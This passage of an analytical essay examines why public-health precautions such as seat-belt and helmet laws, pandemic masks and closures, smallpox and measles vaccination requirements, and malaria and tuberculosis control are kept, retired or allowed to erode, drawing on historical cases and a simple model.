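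Some British politicians openly defended the law as paternalistic but still worth having, and I think that is the better defence. Having to fasten a belt or helmet is a small loss of freedom, and it may save a life. In 1977 *The Lancet* called the seat belt "a singularly effective restraint on violent forward motion". This defence doesn't require inventing victims, but it does weigh a person's freedom against their own safety, which Mill thought the state should not do. Defenders of other compulsory precautions, including pandemic masks, have since cited the belt as a trade-off that nearly everyone accepts.

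Seat-belt laws are slightly easier to justify under Mill's harm principle, since an unbelted passenger can be thrown against other people in the car. Otherwise the liberty argument applies to belts and helmets in much the same way. It explains why people objected to both laws, but not why helmet laws were repealed while seat-belt laws lasted.

### Why the two laws had different fates

Britain's experience, the reverse of America's, shows that helmet laws are not inherently unacceptable. The government made helmets compulsory in 1973 with little press attention, while seat belts caused a decade of argument. Weston points out that few members of Parliament rode motorcycles, and that they could treat riders as reckless youngsters in need of a parent. A belt law would affect about half the population, including members themselves. Parliament had also approved the power to require helmets in 1962,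 before hostility to the "nanny state" had grown.

American motorcyclists were a minority too, but they were organised. Jones and Bayer, in *Paternalism and its discontents*, credit riders' groups with winning repeals despite overwhelming evidence that helmet laws save lives. In Pennsylvania, insurers and hospitals warned of higher medical costs but lost to a campaign that presented helmets as a matter of adult choice. A rider who hates helmets may care about little else in state politics, while a voter who mildly favours helmet laws will rarely choose a candidate because of them.

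Enforcement probably also helps explain why belt laws outlasted helmet laws. Police can easily spot a rider without a helmet, so almost every rider obeyed, and those who hated the rule could escape it only by changing the law. Drivers who disliked belts could simply leave them off. Under secondary laws, which let police ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offense, they were seldom punished. Weak enforcement led to more deaths, but it may have protected belt laws from repeal while most drivers were not yet ready to comply. States tightened the laws later, when more drivers already wore belts and had no reason to object.

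Federal pressure also mattered, and the events of 1995 were close to an experiment. A federal funding condition had covered both helmets and seat belts, and Congress removed only the helmet requirement. Within two years states were repealing helmet laws again, while belt laws stayed and became stricter. The same thing had happened to helmet laws after 1976. This is what the outside-enforcer explanation predicts. But Congress dropped the helmet requirement because riders had lobbied against it, so some states might have repealed their laws even if the penalty had stayed.

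Federal money was not always decisive either. New York and many other states passed belt laws years before there was a penalty for lacking one, and New Hampshire has accepted the penalty rather than pass a law. Seventeen states require helmets for all riders, though they would face no federal penalty for dropping the requirement.

Belt laws also had wealthier backers. A campaign by carmakers got them through dozens of legislatures that had refused to act a decade earlier. Motorcycle makers endorsed helmets, but unlike carmakers, they faced no federal rule that would make them install expensive equipment if helmet laws failed.

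Habit seems to have done more to sustain belt use than helmet use. Colorado's riders had worn helmets almost without exception for years, yet about four in ten stopped once they were free to. The majority kept wearing them, out of habit or conviction. The evidence on belts is thinner because so few states have repealed their laws. The closest test is New Hampshire, which has no belt law for adults. Roos reported in 2020 that about 70 percent of people there wore belts, far above the roughly 14 percent who did so nationally in 1984. They may have picked up the habit from driving in other states, from parents or from years of publicity. But use was still some 20 points below the national rate, so habit does not fully replace a law.

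Cars make that habit easier to keep. The belt hangs beside the driver on every trip and costs nothing extra to use. Carmakers could also still offer the persistent reminders that NHTSA could no longer require. Ford introduced an intermittent chime and light that lasted up to five minutes, and an early study found that it raised drivers' belt use by 7 percent. Other manufacturers soon planned their own versions. These reminders are a milder form of the interlock, since the car still starts and the driver can ignore them. A motorcyclist has to buy a helmet, carry or store it after each ride, and remember to put it on without a reminder from the motorcycle.

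## Why were most pandemic measures abandoned?

When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, most governments closed schools and businesses and told people to stay at home, and many later required masks in public. By mid-2023 almost all of these rules had ended. Many were retired because vaccination and past infection had made the disease far less deadly. Others eroded, and some American states came out of the pandemic with weaker powers to control an epidemic than they had before. American cities had also imposed and then dropped restrictions during the influenza pandemic of 1918–1919, but more quickly.

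### San Francisco's masks

On 17 October 1918, when more than 2,000 people in San Francisco had influenza, the city's Board of Health voted to close schools and places of amusement. Owners of theatres and dance halls supported the closure, according to Influenza Encyclopedia's *San Francisco*. The epidemic had already reduced their takings, by 40 percent in one owner's estimate, and they hoped closing would end it quickly.

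A week later the city required everyone to wear a mask in public. Officials appealed to wartime patriotism, and the Red Cross called anyone who refused "a dangerous slacker". Most people complied, though some wore chiffon veils or other flimsy cloth. On 27 October alone, police arrested 110 people for going without a mask or wearing one badly. Most paid a $5 fine, but a few went to jail, and the chief of police warned that he could run out of cells. In November a police photographer caught the mayor, James Rolph, and the health officer, William Hassler, without masks at a boxing match, and both had to pay fines.

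Rolph ended the mask order on 21 November. A whistle sounded at noon, and people threw their masks into the streets. By 7 December cases were rising again, and he asked everyone to put their masks back on. The Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, refused to make masks compulsory. Cases had dipped briefly, and one supervisor called a new order unfair to the city's businessmen, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Mask Slackers of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*. The board gave way after the city recorded more than 600 new cases in a day, and the second order began on 17 January.

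This time the opponents formed an Anti-Mask League, which attracted more than 2,000 people to a meeting. Its founders included several doctors and one of the supervisors. *Unmasking History* identifies its leader as Mrs E.C. Harrington, a lawyer, suffragette and civil-rights activist. Rolph lifted the order on 1 February, after the Board of Health decided that the epidemic had eased enough. The league may have hastened that decision, but the danger was also falling, so this case is weaker evidence for the power of organised opponents than the repeal of helmet laws.

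San Francisco's experience doesn't show whether the masks worked. Hassler boasted that no other large city in the world had checked its epidemic so quickly. Markel, Lipman and colleagues compared 43 cities in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, and San Francisco had the fifth-highest death rate. But deaths there peaked on 29 October, four days after masks became compulsory. Victims typically died about ten days after catching influenza, so infections had probably begun to fall before the order took effect.

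### What closures achieved in 1918

Most cities relied mainly on closures. Of the 43 that Markel and colleagues studied, 34 closed schools and banned public gatherings at the same time, usually for about four weeks. Cities that acted sooner generally had lower death rates. Over 24 weeks, the median was 451 deaths per 100,000 people in the faster half and 580 in the slower half. Cities that kept their measures longer also did better.

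*Back to the Future*, a review of the 1918 pandemic, reports that officials usually lifted restrictions within two to eight weeks of imposing them, and that the virus then resumed spreading efficiently. Deaths typically rose again. Many cities had a second peak of deaths, but none had one while its first set of measures was still in force.

These comparisons may give closures too much credit. Influenza reached many eastern cities first, which gave them less warning, and they tended to act late and briefly, but they could also have suffered more for other reasons. Some of the dates are also disputed. Markel and colleagues date Chicago's action to two days before its death rate reached twice the normal level. According to *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*, the only measures that day were a state ban on public funerals and a city instruction to teachers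 to inspect their pupils. Chicago's most tangible action came three weeks later, when deaths peaked. One wrong date would not overturn a pattern across 43 cities, but the critique adds that readers cannot check the others.

Economists who re-examined these cities disagree about how much the measures reduced total deaths. Correia, Luck and Verner (2022), in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, found that fast and strict measures halved peak deaths and cut total excess deaths by 24 to 34 percent. Barro (2022), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, also found lower peaks, but the effect on total deaths was small and could have been due to chance. He suggests the measures may have been too short, at about a month each, or may have mainly delayed deaths.

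Lifting the 1918 closures after a month was erosion if longer closures would have saved lives. But if closures only delayed deaths, continuing them made sense only while something better, such as a vaccine, was on the way, and in 1918 nobody was close to an effective one. In 2020 people could reasonably hope for a vaccine, so each month of delay was worth more.

### Staying home and wearing masks in 2020

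Restrictions lasted much longer during COVID-19, long enough for researchers to see how compliance changed. Researchers combined 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries with phone-location data from 124, covering March to December 2020, before vaccines were widely available. They compared people's behaviour with behaviour in the first month of their country's restrictions, adjusting for how strict the rules were at each point. The table shows the changes in survey answers on a five-point scale.

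| Behaviour | Change after 5–6 months | Change after 7–8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

The phone data showed the same decline in distancing. After five to six months, people had reversed 44 percent of their initial increase in time at home and 46 percent of their initial cut in trips to shops and places of recreation. Distancing then increased slightly in the autumn, partly because deaths were rising again.

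*Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites surveys that found declining mask use in five cities in Australia, Britain and the United States. But YouGov's *COVID-19 Global Behaviours and Attitudes*, based on surveys in 29 countries and territories, reported in May 2021 that mask-wearing and handwashing were still widespread while home isolation was declining.

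Many people blamed the decline in distancing on "pandemic fatigue", a growing weariness with precautions and a loss of motivation to follow them. There is good evidence that this feeling exists. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* reports surveys of more than 34,000 people in Denmark and Germany, in which people with more fatigue said they complied less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, the researchers manipulated this loss of motivation and found that it reduced the intention to comply.

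General weariness should have reduced mask-wearing too, but mask-wearing rose in the 14 countries. Burden better explains why people kept wearing masks but distanced less. Each month without seeing friends is probably harder than the last, whereas people get used to masks, which also became easier to buy during 2020. Financial hardship explains less than one might expect, because distancing fell further in rich countries than in poor ones. Distancing fell least in countries where people tend to trust strangers, perhaps because staying at home seems pointless if nobody else is doing it. Trust in government made little difference.

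*Flagging vs rising adherence*, a researcher's account of how the project began, reports that some governments that responded slowly, including Britain's, had cited doubts about whether people would keep to the rules. Reported distancing did fall, but only by about 15 percent in the first five to six months. Governments should have expected some decline in adherence, but it was a poor reason to delay.

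### Retired or eroded?

American states had dropped their general indoor mask mandates by the end of March 2022. The World Health Organization ended its global emergency on 5 May 2023, and the US public health emergency expired six days later, after more than three years of renewals. By then few Americans still faced closures or mask rules, so the expiry mainly affected payment and data reporting. For example, private insurers no longer had to pay for home tests, and laboratories no longer had to report COVID-19 results to the federal government.

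Ending the closures counts as retirement because they had placed an enormous burden on children, workers and businesses, and by 2022 vaccines could prevent most severe illness with a far smaller burden. Ending general mask rules was mostly retirement too. Masks still blocked as much virus as before, but the infections they prevented were now much less likely to have been fatal. However, people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines lost a protection they still needed.

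Masks do more good in hospitals than in shops because hospitals bring infectious people close to frail ones. Wearing masks is also less of a burden there, since staff already know how to do it. Many American hospitals nevertheless dropped their building-wide mask requirements around the time the federal emergency ended. Some have since brought them back for the winter, when respiratory viruses are most common. A winter rule keeps much of the benefit for less trouble, so these hospitals retired only the part they needed least. Those that dropped masks altogether probably let a useful precaution erode.

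The CDC also loosened its isolation advice in stages. In December 2021 it cut the recommended period for people with COVID-19 from ten days to five. In March 2024 it dropped the fixed period and advised people to stay home until they were improving and had been free of fever for a day, then to take extra care for five more days. Immunity had made infections less deadly, but some people were still contagious when they went back to work. The looser advice therefore made sense for the average person but left more of the risk with the old and the sick. It may have changed little in practice, since many people had already stopped testing.

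### Cleaner air and sewage testing

Ventilation and air filters protect people without requiring them to do anything, and they remove other airborne viruses too, so immunity to COVID-19 is little reason to give them up. In May 2023 the CDC recommended at least five air changes an hour in occupied rooms. That year ASHRAE, an American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published Standard 241, which sets out how much clean air a room needs per person to limit airborne infection.

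Both are voluntary, and building owners have to meet the ASHRAE standard only where a law, building code or contract requires it. Few places had made better ventilation compulsory during the pandemic, so there was little law to repeal. What remains is mostly guidance and the equipment that schools and offices bought at the time. The equipment may last many years, but only if someone keeps paying for filters and electricity.

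The case for keeping sewage testing is even stronger. Infected people shed viruses in their waste, so a laboratory can detect an outbreak before many of them see a doctor. The CDC launched its National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020, and health agencies now also use it for measles and bird flu. From 2021 to 2024 the federal government put more than $500 million of COVID relief money into the system, but Congress gave it no regular funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*.

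Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) reported in February 2026 that a new spending law seemed to have averted the crisis. But the American Society for Microbiology warned that the CDC had used up its emergency money and would have none for the national programme after 30 September. By June, a proposed budget would have cut the system's funding from $125 million a year, which is less than 40 cents per American, to $25 million, according to Maxwell School's *Larsen Speaks to Newsweek About Funding Cuts* (2026).

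Losing the federal money would not shut down the whole network at once. Several state agencies said they would continue testing after the autumn, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026). More than 100 sites were at greater risk because the company Verily tested them directly under a CDC contract. States also have less money to replace the federal funding. Abramsky (2026), in *Experts Sound the Alarm*, reported that states and local communities lost an estimated $11.4 billion in pandemic response funds between January 2025 and December 2026.

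Sewage testing requires no effort from the public and has provoked far less opposition than masks. If it shrinks, the main reason will be that Congress funded it only temporarily, even though the need for it is lasting.

### Health officials with less authority

State legislatures also restricted the powers health officials had used. At least 16 states limited officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation, according to a Kaiser Health News analysis summarised in *At least 26 states have limited public health powers during pandemic* (Becker's Hospital Review). Kansas acted first in 2021, according to LawAtlas (2024), and let its counties issue weaker orders than the governor's. Utah limited how long emergency orders could last, and North Dakota required elected officials to approve health officers' actions.

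States kept restricting health officials' powers after the emergency ended. *Policy Trends Shaping Infectious Disease Prevention in 2026* (2026), from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials, describes three laws passed in 2025. Montana barred local health boards from requiring vaccines or medicines as part of quarantine. Utah stopped health departments from issuing "orders of constraint", which they could use in an emergency to ban gatherings or impose isolation. Kansas ended local health officers' power to limit gatherings and stopped asking police to help enforce health orders. The Kansas legislature passed its law over the governor's veto.

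Counting the emergency laws that states have passed since 2021 can exaggerate the damage to public health authority. LawAtlas' *Laws Addressing Public Health Authority to Respond to Emergencies* notes that some of these laws strengthened it. Powers that one official loses may also remain with another. In Kansas, for example, the health secretary can still order isolation and quarantine.

James Hodge, who directs a centre for public health law at Arizona State University, defended the changes to NPR, saying they add accountability to some of the most restrictive measures in American public health (Buffalo Toronto Public Media, *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks*, 2026). This is a fair argument for letting legislators review an order once it is in force, but a weaker one for making officials get permission first, because the 1918 evidence suggests that delay leads to more deaths.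 It doesn't justify removing a power altogether. Immunity to COVID-19 made many orders unnecessary, but it didn't reduce the need for quarantine powers in outbreaks of other diseases, so the loss of those powers counts as erosion.

### Were masks easier to justify than seat belts?

In *Traffic safety lessons ignored in confronting COVID-19*, the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans argues that the case against compulsory seat belts is much stronger than the case against compulsory masks, because going without a belt directly threatens only the person who does it, while going without a mask threatens everyone nearby. Yet Americans came to accept belt laws, while many fought mask laws in the name of freedom.

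Evans is right that masks fit Mill's harm principle better, if they protect other people by a worthwhile amount. One of the best tests was a randomised trial in 600 villages in Bangladesh, led by the economist Jason Abaluck. Giving out masks and encouraging people to wear them raised mask use from 13 to 42 percent and reduced confirmed infections with symptoms by roughly a tenth. The benefit was clearer for surgical masks than for cloth ones. Universal use might achieve more, but the trial tested encouragement, not a legal mandate. Comparing places with and without mandates is difficult because places that impose them may also be more cautious in other ways.

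Masks had a real benefit, but it was less certain than that of seat belts and shrank as immunity grew. Masks were also more burdensome. A driver can usually forget a seat belt after fastening it, but a mask stays on the face for hours, muffles speech and prevents deaf people from reading lips.

Masks are easier to defend in principle because they protect other people, but this also makes their use harder to sustain. The wearer bears all the discomfort and much of the benefit goes to strangers, so each person has less reason to keep wearing one. Hospital staff face the same problem when they clean their hands before touching a patient.

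Evans also compares decades of belt laws with only the first two years of mask rules. Belt laws had bitter opponents in the 1980s, but an essay on Bunk, a history website, suggests that parents were already used to buckling up their children. Tennessee's child-seat law, the first of its kind, took effect in 1978, and other states passed their own before any state required belts for adults. Mask rules started with adults, and Tennessee banned most mask mandates during the pandemic. The public also had less time to get used to mask rules before the danger fell.

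### The effect of calling a measure temporary

Governments presented most pandemic restrictions as temporary, which probably made people more willing to accept them. San Francisco's theatre owners supported closing their own businesses because they expected the closure to be short. *Understanding public support* describes a German experiment in which making a lockdown longer reduced acceptance, while making it more extensive had little effect. In a Spanish survey, people were less willing to accept longer confinements. These studies varied the length of a lockdown, not whether officials called it temporary, so they support the point only indirectly.

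This makes it harder to keep a measure going. People who agreed to wear masks for a few weeks may feel that they have done their part, even if the virus is still spreading. San Francisco's supervisors passed the first mask order within days but resisted the second for about a month. Emergency law creates a similar expectation. An emergency order usually lapses unless someone renews it, so keeping it takes repeated decisions. This is a sensible safeguard against officials who want to keep extraordinary powers, but it can also end funding for harmless measures such as sewage testing.

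Temporary measures can become permanent, as Britain's seat-belt law did after its trial period. Parliament had to decide whether to keep that law, but the American COVID emergency could expire without anyone deciding whether hospitals should keep using masks in winter or who would pay for sewage testing.

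## Can a precaution be undone by its own success?

Congress may cut sewage testing at a time when few Americans are worried about an epidemic. Some public-health specialists see this as part of a general pattern. When a precaution works, people stop seeing the harm it prevents but still feel its burden, and eventually they decide it isn't worth the trouble. Cohen, Smith and colleagues call this the "out of sight, out of mind" paradox in *Malaria resurgence* (2012).

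### A simple model

A small model makes the argument more precise. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose people at first value a precaution's benefit at B, and that this perceived benefit halves every h years as long as they see no harm. The burden starts at a smaller amount, b, and halves every k years as people get used to it and technology makes it easier. After t years the perceived benefit is B × 2^(−t/h) and the burden is b × 2^(−t/k). Support fails when the two become equal, which happens after

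log₂(B/b) ÷ (1/h − 1/k) years.

If k is no larger than h, the burden shrinks at least as fast as the perceived benefit, and support never fails. The table shows how long support lasts when the perceived benefit halves every 5 years.

| Burden | Benefit starts at 8 times the burden | Benefit starts at 16 times the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 15 years | 20 years |
| Halves every 10 years | 30 years | 40 years |
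| Halves every 5 years | Never fails | Never fails |

With a constant burden, doubling the initial benefit buys only five more years. Making the precaution steadily easier buys far more.

The formula leaves out new outbreaks, which remind people of the harm. If an outbreak restored the perceived benefit to its starting value every ten years, even the precaution with a constant burden in the table would never lose support. A vaccine that prevented every outbreak could therefore lose support sooner than one that allowed a few. The formula also leaves out law, which can keep a precaution in place after most people have lost interest in it. Nor does it include organised groups, which can end a precaution despite majority support.

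### Compulsory smallpox vaccination in England

England offered free smallpox vaccination from 1840 and made it compulsory for infants in 1853, with a penalty for parents who ignored a notice. Enforcement was weak at first. Until 1861, according to *Rise and Growth of Vaccination Law* (Stephens, 1903), Parliament had not authorised the guardians, the local officials who ran poor relief, to appoint someone to bring prosecutions. The Court of Queen's Bench then ruled that a parent who had paid one fine could not be punished again, even if the child remained unvaccinated.

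Parliament passed a stricter law in 1867, and opponents were soon petitioning for its repeal. By 1871 there were enough of them that the government set up a committee of inquiry. The model does not explain this revolt, because smallpox was still highly visible. An epidemic in the early 1870s killed tens of thousands of people in England and Wales. But the burden had grown, because the new law let magistrates fine the same parent repeatedly for refusing vaccination.

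Leicester became the centre of resistance, and tens of thousands of people marched there against the law in March 1885. Local guardians in many places stopped enforcing it. By the late 1880s it had lapsed in about 120 towns and districts, according to the *Biographical Memoir of Mr. Wm. Tebb*, an admiring account of an anti-vaccination campaigner that may exaggerate. Leicester's officials believed it was better to find each case quickly and isolate the patient and the household. But Glover, in *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester*, pointed out in 1894 that the town still relied on vaccination for this. Its medical officer, inspectors and nurses had all had a second dose, and they gave one to the other people in the patient's house.

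After a royal commission had studied vaccination for seven years, Parliament added a conscience clause in 1898. A parent could now escape the penalty for refusing vaccination by satisfying a magistrate, within four months of the birth, that he conscientiously believed it would harm the child. According to *The Vaccination Bill*, a hostile editorial of the time, ministers expected the clause to promote vaccination. Some magistrates applied it loosely. During a smallpox outbreak, a medical weekly complained in *Annotations* (1901) that fathers were getting exemption certificates merely by saying they would take the risk.

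In 1907 Parliament made exemption easier still. Parents could now sign a declaration before a commissioner for oaths, for about a shilling, instead of having to persuade a magistrate in public. The same weekly called the bill *The Surreptitious Abolition of Compulsory Vaccination* (1907). Compulsion formally ended in 1948, when the National Health Service began.

An anonymous writer in *The British Attitude Towards Vaccination Laws* (1913) blamed the exemption for weakening compulsory vaccination. The writer argued that people resist any compulsion until strict enforcement makes it a habit, as had happened with compulsory schooling, and that if a law offers an easy way out, more and more people will take it. This explanation fits the English case better than fading memory of the disease does, at least for the years before smallpox became rare.

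Events in Glasgow support the model's assumption that visible harm creates demand. Smallpox broke out there in April 1900. By the end of the year the city had more than 400 cases, but only 8,001 people over ten had been revaccinated. In 1901 the disease spread rapidly and the number revaccinated rose to more than 400,000, roughly half the population, according to *Progress in State Medicine* (1903). The public-health doctor John McVail concluded that a few cases do not frighten enough people, so a city that relies on fear will vaccinate too late to prevent an epidemic.

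### Measles and American school requirements

Every American state requires children to be vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) before they start school. The United States eliminated measles in 2000, meaning that the virus no longer spread there continuously, and few parents since then have seen a case. Yet 95.2 percent of kindergartners had received their MMR doses in the 2019–20 school year, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026), just above the 95 percent that health officials consider necessary to prevent outbreaks. School requirements had apparently kept vaccination high for the two decades after elimination.

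By 2025–26 the figure had fallen to 92.4 percent, and only 11 states still reached 95 percent. Over the same six years, the share of kindergartners exempt from at least one vaccine rose from 2.5 to 4.2 percent. Religious and personal exemptions account for all of that increase.

Exemptions do not explain the whole decline in vaccination, because they rose by 1.7 percentage points while MMR coverage fell by 2.8. CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners*, updated in August 2026, reports about 280,000 kindergartners without proof of full MMR vaccination but only about 155,000 with any exemption, so at least 125,000 were attending school with neither proof nor an exemption. Some had presumably been vaccinated but not handed in the paperwork, but schools were evidently not enforcing the rule strictly.

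Measles cases in the United States rose from fewer than 300 in 2024 to 2,289 in 2025 (the 2025 figure is from Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years*, 2026). There had been 5,412 cases in 2026 by mid-November, and the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the country's elimination status, according to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026). States have since raised their count of measles deaths in 2026 to 15, according to Robinson's *The States Where Parents Can’t Claim Religious Vaccine Exemptions*.

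Fading memory does not explain the timing well. Parents had been forgetting measles for twenty years before vaccination fell, so something else must have changed around 2020. In *A Look at Recent Changes to State Vaccine Requirements for School Children* (2025), the health-policy organisation KFF points to misinformation, declining trust in health authorities and a growing partisan divide. The same factors help explain the raw-milk revival and the campaigns against fluoridation. Maxmen's *The US Long Treated Measles as a Preventable Tragedy* (2026) also blames misinformation, along with federal actions during President Trump's second term.

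Federal policy since 2025 can explain only part of the decline. Exemptions had already reached 3.6 percent in 2024–25, and most children starting kindergarten that year had received or missed their vaccines before Trump returned to office. But exemptions then rose by 0.6 points in one year, having risen by about 0.2 points a year until then. Forgetting may still have contributed by making parents easier to mislead, since few had seen what measles does.

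How easily parents can opt out seems to matter more than how well they remember the disease. In 2025–26, 17.5 percent of Idaho's kindergartners had an exemption, compared with under 1 percent in each of five states that restrict non-medical exemptions, according to Advisory Board's *Daily Briefing* (2026). Parents in Idaho had not forgotten measles any more than parents in California had. The comparison may overstate the effect of strict laws, because states that pass them probably have more parents who favour vaccines. Some of those laws were also responses to visible harm. California ended its personal-belief exemption in 2015, months after an outbreak that began at Disneyland, and New York ended its religious exemption during a large outbreak in 2019.

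The recent outbreaks have not had that effect in most states. At least ten changed their rules on school and childcare vaccines in 2025, nine of them in ways that could increase exemptions. Texas parents can now download an exemption form they used to have to request in writing, and in Utah an exemption stays valid when a child changes schools, according to KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026). As with England's 1907 change, the requirement remains but is easier to avoid.

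No state has abolished its requirements, though Florida came closest. Its governor and surgeon general announced in September 2025 that they wanted to end school mandates, but the Republican speaker of the state House, Daniel Perez, refused to take up the issue the following April. He told reporters he was worried about children going without "vaccines that have been working for decades" (Sheridan 2026, *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*). For Perez, the vaccines' long record of success was a reason to keep them. In KFF's polling, 81 percent of parents supported requiring measles and polio vaccination for public school, with some exceptions.

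Florida's health department then tried to drop the four school vaccine requirements it could remove without the legislature, including those for hepatitis B and chickenpox (Sheridan, 2026, *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*). It paused the plan in October after opponents filed a legal petition (Pedersen, 2026, *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*). The department could not remove the measles requirement this way because it is in a statute, which only legislators can change.

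### Malaria returns when the spraying stops

Malaria control depends more than vaccination does on continued funding from governments and foreign donors, and less on persuading parents. Cohen and colleagues searched the medical literature for every resurgence, which they defined as a rise in malaria lasting more than one year or season in a place where control measures had reduced it. They found 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. Two reviewers then sorted the causes that other researchers had suggested for each one.

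Weakened control programmes were blamed at least in part for 68 of the 75 resurgences (91 percent). The most common reason the programmes weakened was a lack of money, cited in more than half of the 68 cases. Mosquitoes' resistance to insecticides or the parasite's resistance to drugs was cited in only 24 of the 75. The table shows four of the cases.

| Place | What control achieved | What changed | What followed |
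|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | Cases fell from 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963 | The programme stopped spraying in 1964 | 538,000 cases in 1969 |
| Thailand | 1.7 percent of blood samples tested positive in 1969 | Foreign aid began to end in 1970 | 8.0 percent tested positive within six years |
| Zanzibar | Infection fell from 76 percent of people in 1957 to under 5 percent in 1967 | The president suspended spraying | 54 percent on the main island by 1973 |
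| India | Yearly cases fell from about 100 million in the early 1900s to 100,000 in 1965 | American supplies of the insecticide DDT ended | 6 million cases in 1976 |

Success weakened only some of the programmes counted in the 91 percent figure. Donors left Thailand because cases had fallen, and Sri Lanka stopped spraying because malaria had almost gone. But India's programme ran short because an American commitment expired, and Zanzibar's president said he believed Africans were "malaria-proof". In the highlands of western Kenya, a local government inherited a spraying programme that cost as much as its entire health budget, so it stopped spraying. Wars and disasters weakened 17 of the 68 programmes.

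The evidence about causes is also thin. Researchers had suggested 273 causes but supported only 45 with detailed analysis, although 27 of those 45 also concerned weakened programmes. Cohen and several colleagues worked for an organisation that helps governments run malaria programmes, so they had a professional interest in concluding that such programmes need steady money. Newman, of the World Health Organization's malaria programme, agreed in *Relegating malaria resurgences to history* (2012) that the greatest threats were financial, not biological.

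A more basic limitation of the review as a test of the paradox is that it collected only resurgences. It therefore cannot show how often governments cut a programme without malaria returning, or how often they kept a successful one going. Cohen and colleagues do report that, of 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria, only four appeared among the 75 resurgences. Some of the other 46, including Taiwan's, had worked in places where malaria spreads easily and had relied on foreign money. Success evidently doesn't always undo a programme, though the literature may have missed some failures.

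### Tuberculosis in New York

Tuberculosis control in American cities depended on public clinics, which traced cases and made sure patients finished months of treatment. Funding fell as the disease declined. Federal funding for tuberculosis programmes ended in 1972, according to *Treatment of Active Tuberculosis in Chicago, 2008-2011*. In New York City, cases nearly tripled between 1978 and 1992, when they reached 3,811, according to *Control of tuberculosis in large cities in developed countries*.

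In 1989, 40 percent of the city's tuberculosis patients did not finish their treatment. Stopping early lets the bacteria survive and become resistant to drugs. By the early 1990s, nearly a fifth of patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had a strain that resisted several drugs.

Budget cuts were only one cause of the epidemic. At least 38 percent of confirmed patients early in the epidemic also had HIV, which makes tuberculosis far more likely to develop. Homelessness had also grown, and the disease was spreading inside hospitals and jails. *Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London* (Hayward and Coker, 2000) attributes the rapid rise in drug-resistant cases mainly to transmission among hospital patients with HIV. A well-funded programme would probably still have faced an increase in cases, but it could have detected the increase earlier and helped more people finish treatment.

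Officials recognised the need for action in 1987 but did not implement a clear plan until 1992. By 1995 the epidemic had cost more than $1 billion. The city improved hospital isolation and expanded directly observed therapy, in which a health worker watches the patient take each dose. Fewer than 50 patients were in such a programme in 1983 and more than 1,200 in 1994, according to *Drug resistance reversal*. By 1998 there were fewer than 1,000 cases a year.

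Chicago later repeated the first part of this history. In 2011, with tuberculosis at a record low, the city considered closing its tuberculosis clinics. After it closed them, patients moved to private doctors and other clinics. Lower demand may justify fewer clinics, but a tuberculosis budget is also easy to cut when most voters have never met a patient and most patients have little political influence. The decay model therefore fits this kind of precaution better than it fits a vaccine that state law requires.

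### How to tell when it is safe to stop

Routine smallpox vaccination is the standard example of a precaution that countries were right to end. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The vaccine occasionally killed people, so continuing to vaccinate everyone would have caused deaths for almost no benefit. Britain and the United States had already stopped in the early 1970s, when the disease reached them only through travellers. Governments still kept stocks of vaccine in case the virus escaped from a laboratory or someone used it as a weapon.

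Low case numbers alone did not show that it was safe to stop a precaution. Sri Lanka had only 17 malaria cases in 1963, but the mosquitoes were still there, and 11 of the 17 people had caught the disease abroad. Smallpox infects only humans and usually causes an obvious rash, so when search teams found no cases, they could be fairly confident that none remained. The World Health Organization required at least two years of searching after the last known case before certifying a country free of the disease.

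Epidemiologists describe the remaining danger with the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one case would infect if nobody had protection. Spraying houses reduces malaria but usually leaves R₀ unchanged, so the disease returns towards its old level when the spraying stops. Ending a precaution is safe if R₀ has fallen below one, perhaps because of better housing or drained land, since each outbreak will then die out. It is also safe if the infection no longer exists anywhere, which is why countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox even though it would still have spread quickly among unvaccinated people. Measles meets neither condition, because it still circulates and its R₀ is above one.

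The same reasoning helps explain a harder case, England's compulsory vaccination law. By 1948 smallpox no longer circulated in Britain, and health officers controlled imported cases by isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts, much as Leicester had done. The global eradication campaign later relied on a similar method. Ending compulsion looks like retirement because a less burdensome precaution had replaced it. The 1907 change that made exemptions easier to get is harder to justify on these grounds, since smallpox was still spreading within the country.

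Governments often cannot measure R₀ well enough to be sure that stopping a precaution is safe. They could stop it in a few districts, watch closely for new cases and restart it if the disease returned. *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination* reports that few researchers had studied such withdrawals and that nobody had published a randomised trial of one. Such a test makes most sense where harm appears quickly and restarting is easy. In Uganda, malaria surged after a successful programme ended, but house spraying worked again once it resumed, according to *Resurgent and delayed malaria*. New York could not simply restart its old tuberculosis programme, because by the time the city acted, many patients had strains that the usual drugs no longer cured.

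## Which explanations fit all the cases?

No single explanation fits every case. The table shows whether each of the eight explanations fits each of thirteen precautions. "Yes" means the explanation predicted what happened, and "no" means it predicted something else or does not apply. Hand cleaning, for example, gets a "yes" under passive protection because that explanation predicts that active precautions will decline, and hand cleaning did.

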